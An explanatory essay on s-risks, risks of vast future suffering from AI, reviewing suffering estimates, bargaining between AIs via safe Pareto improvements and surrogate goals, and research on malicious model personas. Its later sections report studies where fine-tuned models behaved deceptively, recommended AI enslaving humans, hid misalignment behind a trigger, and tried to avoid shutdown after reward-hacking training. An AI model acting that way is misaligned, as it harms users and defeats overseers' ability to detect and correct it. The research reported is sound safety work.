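| Behaviour humans would consider crazy or extreme | −10 (with a question mark) | – |
| Unknown physics that lets the AI enlarge the universe or make it last longer | −100 | −70 |
| Preserving wild nature on Earth and elsewhere | – | −0.2 |
| Environmentalists' simulations of nature | – | −3 |
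| Simulations people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| **Total** | **−210** | **−228.2** |

The human-inspired future scores worse by 18.2 units. Human empathy makes the experiments less cruel, but people are also more likely than an arbitrary AI to want many conscious simulations. Some of these might contain horrors, such as video games with sentient monsters. If the entry for conscious simulations were −80 instead of −100, the human-inspired future would score slightly better.

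The entry for unknown physics makes up almost half of the uncontrolled AI's total. If enlarging the universe is impossible, the totals become −110 for the uncontrolled AI and −158.2 for the controlled one, and the gap widens. Tomasik also considers an uncontrolled AI that wants to minimise something, such as cancer. It would prefer a smaller universe, so he changes the entry for unknown physics from −100 to +50, which brings the AI's total to −60.

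Neither total includes near misses. Tomasik says that his analysis has huge error bars and that considerations he left out might dominate. The numbers are therefore not evidence that an AI takeover would reduce suffering. On his assumptions, it matters a great deal whether people would fill their simulations with victims. Counting happiness could also easily reverse the ranking. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 would prefer the human-inspired future if it contained at least 1,820 more units of happiness than the other.

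### Why people may underestimate the danger

In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor argue that the probability of astronomical suffering can be high even if each scenario is unlikely, because only one has to happen. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one occurring would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Althaus and Gloor cite research showing that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen.

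However, the routes are not independent, because most of them require that digital minds can suffer. If the probability of that were 10%, the routes that depended on it could not have a combined probability above 10%, however many there were. The argument is a good reason not to dismiss s-risks just because each route sounds far-fetched, but it does not establish that their total probability is high.

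Althaus and Gloor also suspect that psychological biases lead people to neglect s-risks. People overestimate how likely good events are and avoid thinking about horrors. They also want to protect themselves and their families, which gives them a personal reason to work for humanity's survival, whereas the victims of an s-risk may be strange minds in the distant future. These biases are real, but people who choose to work on s-risks may be unusually pessimistic, and we cannot tell from a list of biases how large the error is.

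Their argument from model uncertainty against the million-to-one ratio of happiness to suffering is stronger, because a small doubt about the model is enough to make such an extreme ratio indefensible. Suppose someone is 99% confident in a model that predicts that ratio, and assigns 1% to a future of the same size with equal amounts of each. Expected happiness is then about 995,000 units and expected suffering about 5,000, a ratio of roughly 200 to 1. In the earlier example of the survival project and the suffering project, this lowers the exchange rate at which suffering takes priority from about 667,000 to about 133.

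The risk of suffering on a vast scale does not make the future bad on balance. Althaus and Gloor themselves expect more happiness than suffering, and plausibly quite a bit more, if one values extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally. They add that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain vast amounts of it, so the median future is less likely to be positive.

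Sotala said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* that some people at the Foundational Research Institute thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction. He added that this depended on many assumptions.

### The case for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that preventing human extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge outcomes by the wellbeing of sentient beings. They compare what future agents will want for others with what present people would want after careful reflection. The two might agree, be unrelated or be directly opposed. They think direct opposition is unlikely because there are many more ways for the two to be unrelated. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would not be specifically opposed to people being happy.

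Indifferent agents might still mistreat the minds they use as tools, and those minds could outnumber all others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that minds designed for bliss or agony would produce far more feeling per unit of resources than minds designed for work. They expect many more agents to want bliss than agony, so the happiness from a modest amount of deliberate kindness could outweigh the suffering caused by indifference. This kindness would mainly increase expected happiness without preventing that suffering, so they concede that settling space looks bad on relatively strong suffering-focused views.

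For people with those views they add that humanity might relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere. They offer some "wild guesses":

- There is a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings or things that people would, on reflection, care about.
- In that case, altruists spend a quarter of their resources on reducing the harm they find.
- Future agents spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones.

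About 5% of these resources would then reduce suffering and 2.5% would create it.

Anthony DiGiovanni, replying to them, thinks 10 to 1 is the highest ratio anyone could justify. He expects the beings that spread most successfully to favour creating more life, along with the suffering in it. At that ratio, 4.5% of the resources would reduce suffering and 10% would create it. The two effects would balance at 21 to 1, and nobody has evidence precise enough to say whether the actual ratio will be higher or lower than that.

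A larger problem is that the calculation counts new suffering only when agents create it on purpose. This leaves out suffering in worker minds and scientific simulations, which is the main harm an indifferent AI would cause.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their conclusion robust only for causes of extinction other than AI. They think preventing an AI takeover is probably good even for someone who cares overwhelmingly about suffering, because a misaligned AI would settle space too. Tomasik's made-up totals show slightly less suffering from an unaligned AI than from humans, and DiGiovanni very tentatively expects the same. The difference is too small and uncertain to guide decisions about AI takeover.

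### Would indifference produce happiness too?

If an indifferent AI can create suffering subroutines by accident, it can also create happy ones. Althaus and Gloor concede this and give two replies. The first is that anyone who gives suffering extra weight would still judge equal amounts of accidental happiness and suffering to be bad on balance. This is correct, but it assumes that suffering deserves extra weight, so it gives a classical utilitarian no reason to worry.

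Their second reply is that more arrangements of matter are very bad than very good. Their example is a Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms for a moment through the random motion of particles. Many people might care if such a brain were in agony, but would not care much whether it felt a few seconds of bliss, because the bliss would have no connection to a life or to anyone's wishes.

DiGiovanni makes a similar argument against Brauner and Grosse-Holz. If a good future must combine pleasure with things like knowledge and friendship, an AI is unlikely to produce one by chance, but pain is bad on its own. Someone who believes that pleasure is good wherever it occurs can reject both versions of the argument.

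Classical utilitarians have more reason to take Fredrickson's hypothesis seriously, since it would make accidental suffering more common than accidental happiness. But Shulman's point about engineered minds applies too, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that the makers of such minds could probably remove most of the suffering while keeping most of the productivity. That would help only if someone with power over the design cared at least a little about the suffering.

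### Can digital minds suffer?

If software cannot feel anything, most of the imagined threats, including suffering subroutines and mind crime, are impossible. People and animals could still suffer on a vast scale if space settlers spread wildlife or factory farms. Sotala and Gloor treat the requirements for suffering as an open question. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent AI would create enormous numbers of victims without trying to. If suffering requires something specific, such as a certain kind of self-model, there would be fewer victims.

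Tomasik leans towards the broader view. In Reducing Suffering's *What Are Suffering Subroutines*, he sees no sharp boundary between humans and simpler processes, only differences in complexity and sophistication. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) suggests that people may consider automated stock trading at least somewhat conscious. It leaves future generations to decide whether such processes matter and how to count them. This seriously complicates any estimate of future suffering, because the total could change by many orders of magnitude depending on how one counts.

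Doubt about whether digital minds can feel anything affects the size of the stakes more than it affects priorities. If there is only a 20% chance that they can, expected digital happiness and expected digital suffering are both four fifths lower than if it were certain. Their ratio stays the same, and so does the weight that suffering must have relative to happiness for reducing suffering to take priority. The doubt weakens the case for prioritising s-risks in particular only if the happiness would mostly be in humans or humanlike minds and the suffering in simple subroutines.

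### Tiny probabilities

Some of these arguments depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. In his near-miss essay on the Reducing Suffering website, Tomasik imagines that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and that a sign flip, an error that makes an AI maximise the suffering it was meant to minimise, would produce the full amount. If the chance of a flip is above one in a million, the existence of values that oppose suffering does more harm than good in expectation. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and does not endorse its conclusion. The conclusion would reverse if the probability were one in two million instead of two in a million, and no evidence could show which figure is right.

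DiGiovanni uses similar arithmetic. He supposes a one-in-a-million chance that humans will spread or simulate wildlife on the scale of a million Earths, which adds one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering in expectation. If a critic says the probability is ten times lower, one can get the same result just by imagining ten times as many planets.

People who distrust such reasoning can set aside sign flips and the enlargement of the universe and still take other s-risks seriously. Suffering among worker minds or in simulations requires only that digital minds can suffer, that they are useful and that whoever controls the AI does not care enough to protect them. The last condition is plausible, since humans already care too little to protect billions of farm animals. The first two are much less certain, but there is no good reason to think their probability is anywhere near as low as one in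 a million.

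## What can be done now, and whether it would help

Preventing s-risks should come first only if people alive today can affect them, even if suffering counts for a great deal and s-risks are fairly likely. The tractability premise is that people can, and Gloor's main reason for believing it is that avoiding a terrible future may be easier than achieving an excellent one. The makers of an AI would have to get nearly everything right to create a utopia, including what people value and what makes a mind happy, but they might only have to avoid certain outcomes to prevent vast suffering.

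But if the worst futures are easy to avoid, people may avoid most of them without special effort, leaving less for extra work to prevent. The premise therefore depends on particular cases in which someone could do something useful that others would not do anyway.

### From fail-safe AI to conflict between AIs

Gloor proposed a first research programme in a 2016 essay on "fail-safe" AI. Most alignment researchers try to make AI do what people want. Gloor wanted some of them to plan for failure, because AIs that escape human control could still differ enormously in how much suffering they cause. For example, engineers might give an AI a simple backup goal that requires no sentient minds, in case they fail to teach it human values. This could prevent some near misses, but only if the engineers noticed the mistake and could still switch the AI's goals. In 2016, nobody knew what kind of system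 they would be dealing with.

The Center on Long-Term Risk later concentrated on conflict. Its 2020 agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, still influences its priorities, according to its *Research* page. Alignment alone may not prevent conflict, since two AIs could each do exactly what their makers want and still fight over territory. The organisation now has one agenda on bargaining between AIs and another on how AI systems acquire malicious traits.

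### Simulated wars and surrogate goals

The bargaining agenda is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how agents bargain that leave every party better off whatever their original strategies were. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it, but the other needs time to verify this, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out what the other has done. They could promise to back down if their demands clash, but a rival that knew about the promise could exploit it by demanding more.

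Suppose, with invented numbers, that the resource is worth 100 units and each AI can demand 60 or settle for 40. If both settle, they share it equally. If both demand 60, they fight a war that destroys 80 units, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 20. They could instead agree in advance to simulate the war and give the whole resource to the simulated winner.

| Choices | Real war if demands clash | Simulated war if demands clash |
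|---|---|---|
| Both demand 60 | 10 each on average | 50 each on average |
| A demands 60, B settles | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| Both settle | 50 each | 50 each |

As long as their demands stay the same, the simulation helps both AIs when they clash and makes no difference otherwise. The AIs also don't have to agree on what a fair split would be, which is one of DiGiovanni's main reasons for considering the approach robust. From a suffering-focused point of view, the simulation must also not contain soldiers who can suffer.

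Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* page, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work at the organisation in 2016, and Baumann published the first post about them a year later. For example, an AI might care about people and also, by design, hate the idea of anyone painting a certain barren asteroid blue. A rival that wanted the AI's territory could then threaten to paint the asteroid instead of threatening to torture simulated people.

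The rival will threaten the asteroid instead of the people only if it benefits from doing so. The AI must therefore give in to threats to paint the asteroid as often as it would have given in to threats of torture, and painting must be slightly easier for the rival than torture. The rival then has no reason to threaten the people. If bargaining breaks down and the rival carries out its threat, it paints the asteroid blue instead of torturing anyone.

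### Why AIs might not use them

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help from his team. His agenda is meant to reduce the chance that they will not.

One reason they might not is that a harmless war encourages high demands. In the example, B might settle for 40 to avoid a real war, but if the war would only be simulated, B does better by demanding 60 whatever A does. A would then get 50 on average instead of 60, so A has a reason to reject the arrangement. To accept it, A needs some assurance that B will demand no more than it would have if A had refused.

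The AIs may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If one wants a simulated war and the other wants to toss a coin, they must bargain again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies agents that submit computer programs able to read one another's code and to renegotiate when their demands clash. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each one prefers to renegotiate. Roughly, an agent can safely accept any fallback that gives its opponent no more than the opponent would have got by conceding. In the example, each AI could get 40 after a clash, leaving 20 units unused.

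B then no longer loses by holding out against A's demand for 60, though it doesn't gain either. A could withhold the fallback if B had raised its demand because of it, but A would have to know what B would have demanded without it. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the proof assumes agents can verify such things precisely. It also assumes that they make their commitments independently. He thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it encourages exploitation.

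Finally, an early decision could rule out a safe Pareto improvement. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal, so the surviving AI could never adopt one. The developers could have avoided this by adding an exception for surrogate goals when no human can be reached. Timing may also matter, because an AI that sets its demands before it adopts a surrogate goal does not yet care about what its rivals will threaten, and so has little reason for restraint.

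DiGiovanni's team is testing whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and it wants to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where doing so is easy. In *CLR's 2027 SPI agenda plans*, published in November 2026, DiGiovanni still expects future AIs to be better placed than people to make these agreements, but worries that early decision-makers will prevent them from doing so. This is a fairly modest claim to tractability. A developer could easily add a clause to its policy, but the clause's value depends on how likely AIs are to rule out these agreements by mistake and on whether companies will listen.

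### Malicious personas

The other agenda is about personas, bundles of correlated traits in a language model. A model learns from its training text which traits tend to occur together, so training that reinforces one may strengthen the others. The researchers worry most about sadism, spite and a desire to punish, because an AI with these traits might cause suffering on purpose.

The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration that included researchers from the organisation. The team further trained existing language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, recommending that AI enslave humans, giving malicious advice and behaving deceptively. In a follow-up article in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026)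 reported such answers in up to 50% of cases. Every model also gave normal answers some of the time.

A control experiment supports the persona explanation. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misalignment did not appear. The code was just as insecure, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. In another experiment, they trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. Those models became misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who did not know about the trigger would have missed the problem.

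Later experiments used data that looked much less suspicious. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) collected more than a thousand examples of a model exploiting flaws in the grading of harmless tasks, such as writing poems. After training on them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced fantasies about establishing a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. In another 2025 study, the Center on Long-Term Risk trained GPT-4.1 only on expressions of unpopular taste in areas such as music and architecture. An average of 15.9% of its answers to the original study's questions were misaligned, even though a developer screening the training data for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Follow-up tests indicated that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause.

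*Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), proposes a simple remedy, which is to tell the model during training to show the unwanted trait. In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters, and the researchers wanted the model to learn only the capitals. They added an instruction to the training examples saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction after training, the model answered in English, in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The same method reduced emergent misalignment.

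But it has side effects. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, found that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait, and that the wanted trait became weaker under ordinary prompts. They improved the results by training without the instruction on some examples they were confident were safe. Safe examples amounting to 5% of the data were enough if repeated until they made up a quarter of the training.

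These experiments are good evidence that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, and that developers may not predict the change. They are much weaker evidence about s-risks. A "misaligned" answer may be bad advice or a fantasy about power, and neither shows a lasting tendency to cause suffering deliberately. For an s-risk to follow, a cruel trait would have to survive all later training and end up in a system powerful enough to act on it.

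The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* makes this link by comparing AIs with people: powerful humans with malicious traits have caused great suffering, and it is easy to imagine powerful AIs doing worse. That is a reason to study the traits, but it does not show that such AIs are likely. The agenda concedes that no particular path to catastrophe stands out, which makes it hard to work backwards from the goal of preventing s-risks. The team chose personas partly because the findings might be useful in many scenarios. Practical reasons also mattered. The Center's *2025 Plans* listed personas as one of three candidate topics and said the choice would depend on tractability, the team's skills and opportunities to work with others.

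### How neglected the problem is

Very few people work on s-risks full-time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists four research affiliates and nine staff, two of whom do conceptual research and four empirical research. According to its *Transparency* page, the organisation spent $28,422 in 2014 and has grown since, but a funding shortfall made its 2023 budget much smaller than its 2022 budget.

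The Center on Long-Term Risk has also lost several leaders. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, who became research director, left that August. Tristan Cook has stayed on as managing director. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the organisation asked donors for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget target and hire more researchers.

By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had eight summer fellows, twice as many as the year before. Six worked on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), "very limited capacity" was holding back the bargaining agenda, so the team set up a four-week online course to find more people for that work. Daniel Tan, an empirical researcher, had been on sabbatical with another alignment team since May, and Vili Kohonen had joined as a new empirical researcher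 in June.

Counting only these people understates how much work bears on s-risks, because ordinary alignment researchers also want to prevent malicious AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevents the misalignment that reward hacking can cause. This suggests that a tiny organisation can influence much larger ones, but also that AI companies would have done much of this research anyway, since they have obvious commercial reasons not to sell a sadistic model. In 2026 the team decided to narrow its empirical work to malevolent personas, which may overlap less with other people's research. Bargaining between AIs looks more neglected, but the researchers working on it expect AIs to find the solution by default.

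Neither agenda does much about incidental s-risks. AIs that bargain peacefully and without spite could still run factory farms or simulations full of suffering because their owners wanted them to. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which proposed a suffering-focused approach to AI governance in 2026, is concerned with this gap, and particularly with the exclusion of animals' interests. One advantage of governance over the technical agendas is that people can check today whether a law or a company's policy protects animals. It is much harder to know whether such protections would last into an age of space settlement.

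### Backfire and missing feedback

Nobody can observe whether the probability of an s-risk has fallen, so researchers have to rely on intermediate results, such as how often a model recommends a rash commitment, and hope to learn something from them about far more powerful systems. DiGiovanni says it is unclear how well evidence from current AIs will transfer to future ones.

Without feedback, people may also fail to notice that they are making things worse. Better alignment could turn a harmless failure into a near miss. Talk of simulated wars could lead AIs to make bolder demands before anyone has agreed to fight only in simulation. DiGiovanni warns that attempts to keep safe Pareto improvements available could have large unintended effects. His team therefore focuses on clear errors of reasoning rather than trying to reshape how models bargain in general.

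### Cluelessness

The most radical doubt comes from people inside the organisation. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that people often have no non-arbitrary grounds for saying whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. Clifton is now a trustee of the organisation, and another co-author, DiGiovanni, leads the bargaining agenda.

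Suppose that an s-risk project will either prevent 1,000 units of distant suffering or cause 1,000, and that the evidence is compatible with any chance of success between 40% and 60%. The expected effect then ranges from 200 units caused to 200 prevented. A donor could instead spare people 10 units of pain today, but her donation would also have unknown effects on the distant future. If those effects cover the same range, the total ranges from 190 units caused to 210 prevented. She cannot say that either choice does more good than harm.

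Kollin and colleagues propose that she "bracket" the distant beings, setting aside those for whom she has no idea what would be best, and decide by the effects on everyone else. The donation then comes out 10 units better. They develop two versions of this rule, and both have the drawback that they can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. They show that a natural extension of the rule to sequences of choices prevents her from making a series of trades that leaves her worse off for certain, which such preferences might seem to allow. They conclude that bracketing favours causes that help in the near term over those aimed at the distant future.

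A person with suffering-focused values could accept all of this and still work against factory farming today. Rejecting bracketing would not justify prioritising s-risks either, because if the donor really is clueless, the ordinary approach of adding up all the consequences gives her no reason to prefer the s-risk project.

The organisation responds by looking for projects about which people are not clueless. It wants its work to look good on balance even after allowing for deep uncertainty about the long-term future, and its researchers are studying when an intervention is robust in this sense. In the example, if better evidence narrowed the project's chance of success to between 55% and 60%, the project would prevent at least 100 units in expectation. Even someone who brackets would then have to count the project, and it would prevent more than the donation, which prevents 10 units.

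Safe Pareto improvements are the most promising candidate, since they are designed to help the parties whatever strategies they start with. But the guarantee covers only those parties. Two AIs that avoid a war keep more resources, and if neither cares about suffering, they may use them to run more minds that suffer. The guarantee also doesn't cover campaigns to promote these agreements, and the organisation has studied how such campaigns might undermine the agreements they are meant to encourage. Its plans for 2026 still included working out under what conditions it could safely put its bargaining and persona research into practice. Much of its work on robustness is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check its progress.
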